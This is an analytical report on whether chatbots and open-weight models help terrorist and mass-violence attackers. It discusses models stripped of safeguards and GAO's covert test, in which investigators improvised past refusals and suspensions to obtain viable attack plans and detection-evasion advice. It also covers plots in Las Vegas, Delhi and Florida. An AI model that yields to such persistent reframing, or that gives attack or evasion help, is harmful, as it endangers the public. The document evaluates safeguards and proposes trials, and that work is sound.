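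On 3 December 2026, the lag was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading Chinese model, and 177 days for Ergo, which Amazon had released two days earlier.

Other measures give somewhat longer delays. Epoch AI, a research institute, found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Lee and Barry (2026) report that the gap in cybersecurity skills was six to seven months in October. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a gap of about seven months on a test of how well models reason from photographs about assembling furniture. That test may be more relevant to coaching than a general score, because it involves helping with a physical task.

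Public tests may also overstate the abilities of open-weight models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones and concluded that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. If that correction applies to Raschka's figure, Kimi K3.1 Pro is about six months behind.

Even six months is not much protection. In June, Anthropic restricted Claude Fable 5's biology answers because of the uplift they could give. By December, anyone with the right hardware could download Ergo, which has the same general score. Ergo may not be as dangerous in biology, since models with the same overall score can have different strengths. A direct test, such as the biological trial that the company Reflection ran on its open-weight model Beam, is a better guide to that danger.

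The lag matters much less for conventional attacks. Planning a shooting doesn't require the best model, so a two-year-old model with its safeguards removed might give most of the help a newer one would. For biological weapons, a delay of a few months gives companies and governments some time to prepare, although they can't build many defences that quickly.

### Skill and hardware

The comparison between the best models understates the gap for someone working alone at home. Marshall (2026), in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, gives the sizes of two American models released in October. Beam has 501 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, and Meta's Muse Spark Open has 816 billion. The memory a model needs is roughly:

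*Memory = number of parameters × bytes used to store each one*

At one byte per parameter, Beam needs about 500 gigabytes of memory and Muse Spark Open about 800. Many laptops have 16 or 32. Compression can halve these requirements, with some loss of quality, but Beam would still be far too big. The small Meta model in Tech Against Terrorism's test has 8 billion parameters and would fit. A lone attacker with a laptop is therefore limited to models well below those in Raschka's comparison, so his lag is longer than three months, perhaps much longer.

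Hadley replies that this is only a logistical barrier. A group with money could run a large model, and someone could run a stripped one as a service for paying customers. He is right that this would remove the barrier, but customers would lose some privacy because whoever ran the service could read their requests. The most worrying case would be a highly capable stripped model that runs on ordinary equipment. Small models keep improving, so the hardware barrier will probably weaken.

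### Whether release adds to the danger

Hadley's main argument is that a company can't take back a model's files once it publishes them, but can still publish them after a six-month delay. Waiting is therefore worth something whenever the company might soon learn more about the danger. He wants developers to try to remove the safeguards from their own models before release and publish the results. If they succeed and the model is highly capable, he thinks a controlled release, or none, may be right.

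In the summer of 2026 Hadley said he knew of no major open release that came with such a test. OpenAI did something close to it in 2025, when it examined how dangerous its gpt-oss models could become if someone deliberately retrained them. METR (2025), which evaluates AI models, reviewed the company's methods, but OpenAI did not ask it to consider people with more resources than the company had assumed. The review therefore did not cover a start-up that heavily retrains the model and publishes its own version, which people with few resources could then download.

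The best reply to Hadley is that one company's restraint may achieve very little. When Amazon released Ergo, Kimi K3.1 Pro had a higher score and had already been available for almost four weeks. If Amazon had held Ergo back, an attacker could still have downloaded the stronger model. The risk a release adds depends on how much better the new model is at the dangerous task than the best one already available. By that standard, most open releases add almost no risk, but a few add a lot.

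This reasoning is persuasive about Ergo but dangerous as a general rule, because small improvements over a year could still add up to a far more capable model without safeguards. It also implies that an American ban would have limited effect while the leading open models come from China. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) says that Washington debated a ban and decided against it.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, also describes projects that a ban could threaten. Farmers in East Africa use a model on their phones to diagnose diseased cassava plants without a signal, and a New Zealand broadcaster builds speech models for the Māori language. Projects like these might not exist if every user had to rent access from a large company. But few of them need a model that will help plan a bombing, so they are a much better argument for open-weight models than for ones stripped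 of their safeguards.

The developer of a popular program for making stripped models defended them to NPR, saying that AI is a tool for retrieving information, much like a search engine. He also fears that a few companies will decide what everyone may ask. The search engine comparison is weak because a search engine can't coach anyone. His worry about concentrated power is more serious, but it doesn't justify lifting every restriction on violent requests. Researchers and police have legitimate uses for stripped models, such as simulating possible attacks, but most could get access through an institution that vouches for them.

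One option short of a ban is to leave material relevant to biological weapons out of a model's training data. Early research suggests this makes models less useful for such weapons, according to NPR. It is harder to undo than refusal training, because removing a model's refusals doesn't supply the missing knowledge. It would work less well against shootings or vehicle attacks, which depend on ordinary facts that a useful model must contain.

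Websites could also stop hosting stripped models. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that Hugging Face had removed one that its makers had marketed for cyberattacks, but that many others remained. Takedowns can't remove copies that people have already saved, but they could make stripped models harder for a casual user to find. Klempner's argument implies that even small obstacles cause some people to give up.

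### How many people would switch

A commercial chatbot's safeguards would be irrelevant if everyone they stopped went straight to a stripped model that was just as good. Otherwise their value depends on how many people switch:

*Share kept from getting help = share the safeguards stop × (1 − share of those who switch)*

Suppose a chatbot's safeguards stop 90 of every 100 would-be attackers. If a fifth of those 90 get help from an openly released model instead, the safeguards still keep 72 people from getting help. If four-fifths do, the number falls to 18. These figures are invented, and nobody has good data on the real ones. An organised group with technical members would probably switch to an open model. An impulsive teenager might not know that models with their safeguards removed exist, or might give up when the first one he tries is slow and gives poor answers.

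Open-weight models probably weaken the case for commercial safeguards most when the attacker is skilled and the task is easy. They weaken it least for biological weapons, where the most capable models matter and few people can run a large model privately. That exception would end if the best open-weight models became capable enough to give real help with such weapons.

A controlled trial could measure several of these things at once. Researchers could give volunteers a harmless practical project and randomly assign them to use the web alone, the web with a commercial chatbot that refuses part of the task, or the web with an open-weight model that doesn't. Some people in the last group should have to find the model and set it up on their own computers, and the others should get it ready to use. If the last group did no better than the group with only the web, Hadley's case would be much weaker.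 If they did far better, but only when someone else had set up the model, the main protection would be the skill and hardware needed to run it.

Developers could also help answer this question by publishing, with each open release, how capable the model remains without its refusals. Police who check plotters' computers for refused requests could record whether the plotters had an offline model and whether it helped them. If models stripped of their refusals became easier to use but stayed rare on those computers for years, the fear that they make other safeguards pointless would look exaggerated. A series of plots in which people turned to such a model after a refusal, and then solved the problem that had stopped them, would be strong evidence that Hadley is right.

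## Researching targets and evading security: what covert tests produced

A would-be attacker doesn't need a model stripped of its safeguards if an ordinary commercial chatbot will produce a plan. In two recent tests, people posing as possible attackers asked chatbots for help. GAO spent hours pressing each of four chatbots, then checked the resulting plans in the real world. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) and CNN asked ten chatbots simpler questions and graded 720 responses. Both tests provide decent evidence about target research, but much less about evading security.

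### How GAO ran its test

GAO chose ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok because they were the most used generative AI platforms as of April 2026. After talking to experts, it chose two scenarios, an explosives attack meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. It randomly assigned two chatbots to each scenario and identified them only by letter in the published results, so readers couldn't tell which company's product had produced which plan.

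Brinsa (2026) describes the procedure in detail in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*. He is a consultant whose speciality is chatbot failures, so he has some interest in finding them, but he is careful about what GAO did and didn't establish. By his account, the investigators used individual accounts and undercover identities to pose as ordinary people with limited knowledge of AI. They first tried prepared requests taken from published research, which failed on all four platforms. They then improvised, basing each new message on the previous answer.

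GAO planned to end each test when the platform produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without any. Every platform produced a plan in less than 12 hours. In each test, the requests triggered safeguards such as refusals, removal of information or account suspension, but the investigators got past them with techniques that GAO called common.

Four tests is a small sample, but the result still means something. If GAO's approach worked only half the time, and the tests were independent, it would have succeeded on all four platforms only about 6% of the time:

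*Chance of four successes in four tests = 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 6%*

The approach probably worked more often than not on the models of spring 2026. The test can't rank the platforms, because it tried only one scenario, once, on each. A chatbot that helped with the grid scenario might have refused the one on explosives. In its reply to GAO, Anthropic disputed the comparison between models, and the test's design supports that objection.

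The undercover identities affected what the companies could see, but the investigators were still skilled, so the 12 hours of testing show only what persistent professionals can do, not what novices can.

### Three bad answers out of 325

According to Brinsa, OpenAI replied that it had reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses from the test and found that three, or about 0.9%, fell short of its current policy. Despite this low failure rate, GAO obtained a plan it judged viable.

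Both findings can be correct because OpenAI graded individual responses, while GAO judged everything it had collected. An attacker may need only one bad answer, and at this rate a persistent user will probably get one. Answers that each comply with the policy can also add up to a harmful plan, since questions about a venue and a public event may both be innocent.

Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of technology and cybersecurity, described a similar conversation with one of the companies, which he didn't name. Its representatives had looked at more than 300 of GAO's requests. They said about a third got harmless answers, a third were refused, and in the rest the model steered the user towards something less harmful, FedScoop reported. Walsh replied that this was "almost showing off their safeguards", because the investigators had got what they wanted anyway.

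His figures also imply about 100 refusals (a third of 300) for a single user in less than 12 hours of testing. A novelist or a nervous parent might get a few refusals on violent subjects, but very few innocent people would get 100. Pausing the account after the first 20 and having someone read the conversation might have stopped the test long before it produced a plan.

Some enforcement followed, but too late to affect the plans. According to Brinsa, one company suspended the covert account after testing had ended. Two others deleted parts of the chat history the next day, but GAO couldn't tell whether the deletions were safeguards or errors. Discovering a real attacker late might still help if the company told the police, because the attacker would need to obtain materials and travel before acting.

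### How GAO checked the plans

GAO's result should be taken seriously mainly because GAO checked parts of the chatbots' plans, while most testers only read the answers. It first decided with experts which parts it could check safely. Its investigators then consulted specialists, including a bomb squad commander at a big-city fire department, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), and a director at an association of electric companies, according to Brinsa. They located materials the chatbots had suggested and visited some of the proposed locations. They built no device, and GAO acknowledged that safety concerns and lack of time had kept it from verifying every step.

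Walsh said the experts confirmed that the explosives would detonate and that the attack on the grid would have an effect. The experts were judging a written plan, so their confirmation doesn't show whether a beginner could follow the instructions without a serious mistake. Brinsa quotes GAO's definition of "viable" as meaning that a person "would likely be able to carry out" plans made with the information, which is narrower than the word suggests. Whether an attack then succeeded would depend on factors such as the weather and the police.

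Investigators who visited the sites found errors, Mascaro reported. One plan had roads in the wrong place, and another site had high walls that would make the targets hard to see. GAO evidently considered these mistakes too small to change its verdict, and it may be right, since an attacker who visited the site could have corrected them as easily as the investigators did. But a visit would take time and might get him noticed, and without one he would be relying on a plan with mistakes he didn't know about.

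The figure of 12 hours covers only the time the platforms took to generate the plans. GAO then needed specialists and field work to establish that the plans were sound. A lone attacker can't ask a bomb squad commander whether the chatbot's instructions are correct, so he must either trust them, at some risk to himself, or spend much longer checking.

GAO concluded that if its investigators had been malicious and had carried out the plans, they "could have caused grave harm". This fairly reflects what the experts told GAO, but it assumes that the plans get carried out, and the sceptics think most plots fail at that stage.

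### Hours instead of weeks or months

GAO estimated that the platforms turned public information into plans within hours instead of weeks or months. This is plausible because a chatbot can find the relevant sources, identify which are out of date, interpret the technical ones and fit the pieces together in one conversation, while a person without one has to do each of these steps by hand.

How much that saving matters depends on how much of a plot consists of research. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plot takes 400 hours of work, of which 80 are research and planning. If a chatbot cuts those 80 hours to 12, it saves 85% of the planning time but only 17% of the total:

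*Share of all effort saved = share spent on planning × share of planning time saved = 0.20 × 0.85 = 0.17*

Under Klempner's rule, a 17% reduction in effort would increase the number of people who persist by about 20%. That effect is real but far smaller than "hours instead of months" would suggest. The saving would be larger for a plot that is nearly all planning, and close to zero for a knife attack in a place the attacker already knows.

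### What the four companies replied

All four companies told GAO that they had improved their products since the test. Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models. OpenAI said it welcomed the chance to respond to the findings and to "the work that remains". SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it "continues to work diligently" to make each new model safer.

Anthropic gave the most direct reply. It accepted that a determined tester can get harmful content out of an AI system, and said it took GAO's finding seriously but couldn't verify it. It also said it uses several layers of safeguards because it assumes any one of them can be defeated. That is a sensible design, but Claude was one of the four platforms that produced a plan, so in this case all the layers failed.

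Google is right that the tested models have been replaced, but the same will be true in nearly every public test. GAO ran its tests in the spring and released the report in November, and by then the companies had newer models. If releasing a new model were enough to answer a finding, almost no outside test could count against a company. A better response would be to repeat the test on the current models and publish the result. GAO shared its findings with companies that asked, according to ABC News, and OpenAI evidently had the conversations it needed to count responses. An independent evaluator could do the same work privately using each company's transcripts, which would also address Anthropic's complaint about verification.

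### Ten chatbots and a 13-year-old

CCDH and CNN tested ten popular chatbots in November and December 2025. Their testers posed as 13-year-olds, showed signs of violent intent, and then asked about places to attack and weapons to use. They judged that about 75% of the 720 responses gave actionable help. Eight of the ten chatbots helped more than half the time.

The CCDH and CNN testers used the default free versions and appear not to have attempted any jailbreak. GAO's investigators met refusals and worked around them, whereas the CCDH and CNN testers usually met none. This is worrying because the youngest and least skilled users then don't face an obstacle Hall had counted on, the time it takes to get past a refusal.

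Google responded that the testers had used an older model, and that the current one gave nothing actionable beyond what people could find in a library or on the open web. OpenAI criticised the testing method. Meta said it had taken steps to fix the problem.

Google's second point may well be right, but it is about uplift, which the test didn't measure. The test was mainly about safeguards. If a child has talked about hurting people and then asks where to find them, a chatbot should refuse even if the address is in a public directory, just as we would expect an adult who overheard the conversation to intervene.

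The 75% figure also depends on what counts as actionable, and CCDH has a reason to define the term broadly because it campaigns for stricter rules on technology companies. If the responses were divided evenly, each chatbot gave only 72, so one that really helps 75% of the time could easily have scored anywhere from 65% to 85%.

The test would have been more informative if the testers had also put the same final questions in conversations with no sign of violence, much as Tech Against Terrorism varied the user's stated purpose in its benchmark. If the chatbots answered 95% of the questions in the innocent conversations and 75% in the violent ones, they were at least responding to some of the warning signs. If they answered 75% in both, the signs made no difference, and the problem would be considerably worse than it appears from the headline number.

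CCDH and CNN showed that an untrained teenager can often get pieces of help by asking. GAO's investigators had to persist for hours to turn the pieces into a detailed plan, and nobody has tested how many teenagers would keep going that long. Neither test shows that an untrained teenager could get a plan like those GAO obtained.

### Target research

All four platforms in GAO's test suggested specific targets, so the chatbots of early 2026 would almost certainly do this for a persistent user. Because the facts they used were public, they mostly save the user time.

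Even a chatbot's speed helps many attackers little, because they have little research to do. People who attack a school, a former workplace or a local place of worship usually know it already, and their grievance often determines the target. Chail's intended victim was one of the most famous people in the world.

The grid scenario is more concerning because most people don't know which parts of an electrical network matter, and public documents about it are hard for an outsider to interpret. A chatbot could help an attacker understand the network as well as work faster, and GAO's experts thought the resulting plans would have had an effect. Uplift in target research is therefore probably larger for infrastructure than for crowds. However, GAO's grid plans were meant to cause economic harm. A power cut usually kills fewer people than a bomb in a crowd, although a long one can endanger patients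 who depend on electrical equipment.

Chatbots might also change what people choose to attack. Someone with a vague wish to do harm could ask for suggestions and get a target he would never have thought of, perhaps one with more people in it. Measurements of time saved wouldn't capture this effect. The suggestion could also reduce the harm, if the target is better protected than the one he would have picked himself.

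The kinds of errors GAO found should become less common, since models can increasingly search the web and read maps and photographs. But better models would still depend on what other people have published, and a wall built last month may not appear in any source a chatbot can reach.

### Evading security

Evading security involves two quite different tasks: avoiding attention during weeks of preparation, and getting past any guards or barriers that protect the target on the day of the attack.

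Both explosives plans that GAO obtained from chatbots included suggestions for avoiding law enforcement's attention, ABC News reported. GAO judged that at least one platform gave enough information to help someone "avoid detection". This is the best public evidence that commercial chatbots will give this kind of advice, but it comes from only two conversations.

It is also much weaker evidence that the advice would work. GAO could check some relevant facts, and its investigators looked into whether buying the suggested materials would trigger reporting requirements. But police also find plotters through informants, worried relatives, suspicious shopkeepers and earlier investigations. A bomb squad commander is better placed to judge whether a device would explode than whether detectives would have noticed its builder months earlier. GAO couldn't test whether police would notice without real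 purchases and police who didn't know about the exercise.

Speed may help a plotter stay hidden even if the advice is useless. Suppose each week of preparation carries a 2% chance that someone notices:

*Chance of staying undetected = 0.98^number of weeks*

A plotter has a 67% chance of going undetected over 20 weeks of preparation, and a 72% chance if a chatbot shortens the preparation to 16 weeks. The true gain is probably smaller, because the weeks a chatbot saves are mostly spent reading at a desk, where there is less to notice than during purchases or visits. Using the chatbot also gives a company a record of the plotter's plans, and in GAO's test that record contained many refused requests.

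Chatbots are least useful for learning about security at the target itself. Details such as the number of guards on duty, which entrance is open and whether staff search bags can change from one day to the next, and venues have good reasons not to publish them. A chatbot without this information may describe typical arrangements as if they were the actual ones. An attacker would then have to trust a guess or go and look, as he would have done without AI. The misplaced roads and unexpected walls in GAO's plans were mistakes about fixed, visible things, and chatbots would probably do no better on details that change.

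CCDH and CNN asked about locations and weapons, so their tests add almost nothing here. Former Boko Haram members have described their own security practices, but an armed faction in north-eastern Nigeria has different things to hide from than a lone plotter in Manchester or Denver. For now, it seems reasonable to think that chatbots help modestly in avoiding careless mistakes during preparation and very little against security at a particular site. The second judgement rests more on reasoning about what information is available than on any test.

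### What a comparison with the web would settle

GAO could have tested its claim about saving weeks and months with little extra work. A second team of investigators, equally skilled and new to the scenario, could have worked with a search engine and no chatbot for up to 24 working hours, the same limit GAO set for each chatbot. The same experts could then have judged both sets of plans without knowing which was which. If the web-only plans had been nearly as good, the claim about months would have been wrong, but a few pages of disconnected notes would have been direct evidence of a large time saving.

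Measuring how much ordinary people gain from a chatbot would require a larger controlled trial. Volunteers could research a harmless task that requires the same skills, such as choosing sites for a surprise public event that meet a long list of conditions, using facts the researchers have checked on the ground. One group would use only the web, and the other would also use a chatbot. The researchers would record how long people took, how many details they got wrong and how many people gave up. If 30% of the web group produced a sound plan, the trial would need about 160 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise to 45%, and many more to detect a smaller rise.

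Such a trial could settle most of the argument about target research. If people with chatbots finished much faster than people without them but were no more likely to succeed, the gain would be convenience. If they were much more likely to finish at all, Klempner's worry about people who would otherwise quit would seem well founded.

A desk exercise can't do the same for evading security, because success depends on whether anyone notices. Organisations already pay professionals to test their guards, and a building's owners could let two groups of volunteers try to bring in a harmless marked object, after one group had prepared with a chatbot and the other with only the web. The guards would know that tests took place but not when. Only the overall difference between the groups could be made public. The test would cover only the day of the attack. To learn whether chatbots help people stay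 unnoticed during preparation, researchers would need police records on how investigators discovered plots with and without AI, including the plots that got furthest.

Police and intelligence agencies hold those records, and GAO may soon be able to ask about them. Congressman August Pfluger requested a separate review of how AI has changed the agencies' counterterrorism work. GAO told MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet, that it had accepted the request but could not begin until staff finished other work.

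## Weapons and explosives: what recorded plots by individuals show

Police and prosecutors have published some of the questions attackers asked chatbots. These people had real targets and sometimes real explosives, so their questions are better evidence of how extremists use chatbots than any tester's prompts. The questions are much weaker evidence of whether the answers made an attack possible or deadlier.

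### The plots ICCT counted

ICCT published its study of such plots in Europe and North America in October 2026. The researchers wanted to know whether AI plays a role in preparing violence, so they excluded the many extremists who use it only for propaganda. They then compared the plots with experts' predictions about misuse, which range from cyberattacks to self-driving cars. The comparison shows which of these ideas extremists have tried.

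In the introduction, the researchers write that they have identified "at least eleven" plots since the beginning of 2025, and then that they analyse twelve. They don't explain the difference there, but nothing important depends on it. "At least eleven" can include twelve, and the extra plot might also have come to light late or fall just outside the stated dates or region.

Either number is small. Hall counted 52 lone-actor attacks across the West in 2024. At that rate, there would have been about 95 in the 22 months before ICCT published, or nearly nine for every plot on its list. The comparison is rough because Hall counted attacks, while ICCT counted plots, many of which never become attacks. The real share involving AI could therefore be lower. It could also be higher, because police often don't publish what a suspect typed into a chatbot.

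ICCT nevertheless writes that AI is "quickly becoming a key feature in terrorist activities". This claim is easier to defend for propaganda than for attacks. In the Montreal case that opens the study, police suspected a teenager of planning to attack a school and alleged that he had used AI "in the potential planning of an attack". Even if he did, the public doesn't know what he asked a chatbot or whether he learned anything from it.

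Broekaert and Webber built a separate database of plots and attacks from 2025, and an extract in Small Wars Journal (2025) describes three uses of AI. Plotters used it to learn about subjects ranging from secrecy to explosives, to create images of the attack they planned, and to refine their tactics in conversation, including how to get materials. This last use is close to the coaching that worries Hadley. But such a database records what people asked for and received, and some of them may have received bad advice or ignored it.

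Specialists at the publication Militant Wire saw "a notable rise" in such incidents during 2025, according to DW. Some rise was to be expected because more people were using chatbots, and in late 2024 Hall knew of only one case.

Some of the evidence comes from the suspects themselves. GNET, the research network that published Heath's article, mentions a man who said he had "used AI" to help make a device thrown onto subway tracks in New York. OECD's *French Teen Used ChatGPT to Plan Terrorist Attacks* (2025) describes a 17-year-old who, with his lawyer, blamed ChatGPT for influencing his radicalisation and his plans. That summary is AI-generated, so it is better used as a lead than as evidence. Such claims also deserve some suspicion, because a suspect looks less responsible if a company's product influenced him.

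### Las Vegas

On New Year's Day 2025, a rented Tesla Cybertruck exploded outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. The driver, a US Army special forces soldier named Matthew Livelsberger, shot himself just before the blast. No one else died, and seven people had minor injuries.

Las Vegas police said a few days later that he had asked ChatGPT about explosives, ammunition and what he could legally buy. Sheriff Kevin McMahill said it was the first U.S. case he knew of in which someone had used ChatGPT to help build a device. OpenAI said the chatbot had given him information already public on the internet and had warned him against harmful or illegal activity.

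Neither the police nor OpenAI described a jailbreak, and he may not have needed one, since hunters and hobbyists ask similar questions.

Livelsberger also had years of military experience, which makes him a poor example of AI turning a novice into a bomb-maker. A federal explosives official said the device was less sophisticated than he would have expected from someone with that background. It might have been cruder still without ChatGPT, or Livelsberger may have cared more about the spectacle than the damage. But one would expect a more sophisticated device if ChatGPT had greatly improved his abilities, so it probably just saved him some searching.

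The FBI described the explosion as the suicide of a decorated combat veteran struggling with post-traumatic stress. Livelsberger had written that it was not a terrorist attack. An attacker's own description shouldn't decide how the case is classified, especially when he chose a building with the president-elect's name on it and left notes about the state of the country. Still, the case counts as a terrorist attack only under a broader definition than the one the authorities used.

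### Delhi

The explosion near Delhi's Red Fort on 10 November 2025 is a much clearer case of terrorism. Umar un Nabi, a doctor and assistant professor, blew up a car he was in, killing himself and 11 other people and injuring 29, according to The Week (2026). India's National Investigation Agency (NIA), which handles terrorism cases, says he was reviving a group linked to al-Qaeda's South Asian branch. In May 2026 the agency filed a 7,500-page charge sheet against ten people, including Nabi, as IANS reported in *Red Fort bomb blast case*.

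The NIA says that a different man, Jasir Bilal Wani, whom it describes as a maker of explosive devices for the group, consulted YouTube and ChatGPT about bombs, rockets and explosives, and followed what he found while he experimented. The Week's *Were ChatGPT, YouTube used for Delhi Red Fort blast?* (2026) quotes the agency calling this the "democratisation of terror technology". These are investigators' allegations, as reported from a charge sheet, not findings by a court.

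It isn't clear from press reports of the charge sheet how Wani got the answers. ChatGPT is supposed to refuse direct requests for help with a bomb. If the NIA is right, he may have used a jailbreak, split the subject into questions that looked harmless, or asked directly and got an answer. The case would be evidence about jailbreaks only if he used one.

A chatbot is most likely to have mattered in this case, out of the three. Wani was allegedly experimenting, and a patient adviser is more useful to someone whose experiment has just failed than to someone choosing a rifle. The group tested a rocket in a forest in Kashmir, and investigators called its approach "almost laboratory-grade", according to India TV (2026).

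But the weapon that killed people in Delhi was a car bomb, so any help with the rocket did not contribute to the deaths. To link ChatGPT to the car bomb, investigators would have to show that Wani's research on explosives was used to build it. He was also watching YouTube, and if he learned a technique from a video and then asked ChatGPT to clarify a detail, most of the help may have come from the video. Headlines about AI tend to omit YouTube, although Deccan Chronicle's *NIA* names both services in its opening sentence.

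The group had other advantages. Nabi started reviving it in early 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He allegedly trained recruits, raised money, and obtained weapons and chemicals. Investigators also recovered documents that they say taught members how to keep secrets, use false identities and carry out attacks. Because the group could already manage most of the other steps in an attack, even a modest improvement in its explosives with a chatbot's help could have had a real effect.

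According to The Week's account of the charge sheet, Nabi chose the Red Fort as a symbol of the Indian state, had not fixed a date, and panicked after police arrested several people in Srinagar. Chatbot use therefore doesn't explain the time or place of the attack either. The arrests may have made the attack smaller or larger than he intended, which makes it even harder to isolate the effect of anything Wani read.

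### Florida State University

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded five at Florida State University, and prosecutors charged a student there. A year later, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, said the accused had asked ChatGPT what kind of gun and ammunition to use and when the campus would be busiest. Bond (2026), in *OpenAI is under scrutiny after two mass shooters used ChatGPT*, reported that Uthmeier had opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI.

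OpenAI called the shooting a tragedy but denied responsibility, saying ChatGPT had given factual answers that people could find anywhere online. If that's accurate, the user didn't need to bypass any safeguards. Someone could ask any one of the questions innocently, as a new student might ask when the campus is busy, but they are far more alarming when one person asks them all.

The accused already had much of what he needed. The county sheriff said he was the son of one of the force's deputies, had taken part in its training programmes, and had access to one of his mother's weapons. He was also a student on the campus where the shooting happened, so he could see for himself when it was crowded. Information from a chatbot about crowding might be more useful to a stranger.

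The answers could still have affected the outcome. Someone who is undecided between two weapons or two times of day may act on whatever the chatbot recommends, even if he could have found the same advice elsewhere. A better-informed choice of time could put more people in danger. OpenAI's defence doesn't rule this out. Assessing the effect would require knowing what he had decided before he asked and whether he changed his plans afterwards.

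Janet Haven, who directs the research institute Data & Society, raised a different concern with Bond. She said chatbots are designed to agree with people and validate them, which can be dangerous for a user who is contemplating harm. Chail's case showed this danger of encouragement, which the concept of uplift does not cover.

Prosecutors charged the student with murder and attempted murder, not terrorism. Bond described the case as a mass shooting, and press reports described Tumbler Ridge the same way. The distinction between mass shootings and terrorism matters a lot to anyone counting terrorist attacks.

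### Seventy deaths

By July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism had counted more than 30 public cases, which were linked to more than 70 deaths and involved at least 11 AI tools. The count covers mass violence as well as terrorism and violent extremism, so it can include shootings like the one in Florida. The announcement doesn't list the cases or explain how the organisation decided that AI had assisted an attacker.

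A few large attacks probably account for much of the total. If the count includes Delhi, Florida State and Tumbler Ridge, those three make up 21 of the deaths, or about 30%. Including or excluding a single attack could therefore change the total a lot. McElroy (2026), in *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks*, presents Delhi as an AI-assisted attack. Accepting that description adds all 11 people Nabi killed to the total, however little Wani learned from ChatGPT.

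The number of deaths AI caused is a different quantity:

*Deaths caused by AI = deaths that occurred − deaths expected if the attackers had not had AI*

Nobody knows how many people the same attackers would have killed without AI. If they would have killed 50 instead of 70, AI caused 20 of the deaths, but if they would have killed 70 anyway, it caused none.

A count of deaths "linked" to AI can include deaths that AI did not cause, unless someone examines each case for evidence that the chatbot's answers mattered. If attackers killed 200 people a year, and half of all attackers consulted a chatbot that was no use to them, about 100 deaths would be "linked" to AI although it had caused none of them. GNET found it difficult to determine the specific impact of AI in any of the examples it discussed.

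The true total could still be higher than 70, because Tech Against Terrorism counts only public cases, and attackers must have used chatbots in others that nobody reported. Hadley has also pointed out that prosecutions lag behind events by months or years, so the models in today's court files are often much weaker than those now in use. The figure of 70 is good evidence that violent people consult AI often enough for companies to plan for it, but it could be far too high or somewhat too low as an estimate of the deaths AI has caused.

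### Who leaves a chat record

Nearly all this evidence comes from people who died or were caught by police. This matters because there are several reasons to think they differ from others who planned attacks.

The most obvious gap in case records is people who gave up. Someone who asked a chatbot about explosives and gave up after it refused doesn't appear in any court file, nor does someone who got a full answer but found it too difficult to follow. The records therefore include few cases in which safeguards worked or the chatbot's help was worthless.

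Police also find some plotters because of what they typed. This distorts the record in ways that are easy to miss. Imagine 200 plotters, half of whom use chatbots. Police catch 50 of the users in advance, because some of them leave incriminating messages, but only 30 of the others. Of those who get as far as an attack, 60% of the users succeed and 50% of the non-users do. The results would be:

| | Used a chatbot | Did not |
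|---|---|---|
| Plotters | 100 | 100 |
| Caught in advance | 50 | 30 |
| Attempted an attack | 50 | 70 |
| Succeeded | 30 | 35 |

In this example, 50 of the 80 plotters in the arrest files had used a chatbot, so someone who read only those files might conclude that most plotters use one. Chatbots did help plotters who got as far as attempting an attack, but users were less likely to succeed overall because more of them were caught. With different numbers, chatbots could help plotters overall, and arrest files alone can't show whether they do.

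ChatGPT appears in all three of these cases, which is unsurprising given its popularity, but its use also leaves records with OpenAI. After the Florida shooting, the company found an account connected to the suspect and gave the information to police. No company holds such records for a model running on a laptop, so cases involving open-weight models are probably underrepresented in public records.

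The record also depends on what officials choose to publicize. Prosecutors and politicians may mention ChatGPT because it makes a familiar crime sound new, or leave it out because a confession is enough to convict. Alondra Nelson, who worked on AI policy in the Biden administration, told Bond that the public shouldn't learn about these tools only from tragic cases, when there is an investigation or a lawsuit. The record would be considerably better if the companies regularly published figures on violent requests, including those that led nowhere.

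Chat records can be unusually good evidence. A search history may show that someone looked up a weapon, but in a conversation he may explain what he wants it for, when he plans to use it, and what has gone wrong so far. The messages are dated, and they can help prove that he intended to kill and lead police to other people involved. This is why the sceptics count the record as a disadvantage for the plotter.

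Leaving a record is less of a risk for someone who expects to die. Livelsberger and Nabi had no trial to fear, and police learning about their plans afterwards would not have stopped them. A record deters such people only if someone is likely to read it before the attack, which is why OpenAI's decision not to report the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account mattered so much. According to Bond, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the company had also flagged the Florida account before the shooting.

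Bahgat reported in *India* (2025) that two men accused of helping Nabi were in custody within a week of the explosion. Anyone who expects to survive an attack has good reason to worry about what a partner has told a chatbot. A careful group might ban commercial chatbots or let only one trusted member use them.

### What a court could establish

Uplift is rarely the issue in a criminal trial. To convict someone of murder, prosecutors have to show that he killed intentionally, and it makes little difference whether he learned about the weapon from a chatbot, a video or a friend. Evidence that he asked ChatGPT about ammunition may help to prove intent even if no one examines whether the answer was useful. A series of convictions in cases involving chatbots could therefore leave the dispute about uplift unresolved.

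Convincing evidence that a chatbot helped a plotter would start with signs that he had got stuck, such as a failed test, a complaint to an accomplice or an abandoned attempt. Investigators would then need a dated conversation in which the chatbot correctly identified the problem, and physical evidence that he followed the advice and that it worked. Experts would also have to check that the solution wasn't in the manuals he owned or the videos he had watched. Records showing that he had searched the web for weeks without success would be especially valuable.

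Investigators could also look for shared mistakes, as teachers do when they suspect students of copying from each other. If a device contained an unusual mistake that also appeared in the chatbot's answer and in none of the plotter's other sources, he almost certainly relied on the chatbot. That would show that the answers affected what he did, but not that they gave him uplift, since in this example they made the weapon worse.

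The Delhi case could supply some of this. Wani was allegedly learning as he experimented, and the 7,500-page charge sheet could contain a lot of forensic detail. If the NIA can match his conversations with successive versions of a device, a judge could see whether his work improved after he got advice. Even then, the defence could argue that he improved through practice, and YouTube would remain a rival explanation unless the conversations contained something specific that the videos did not.

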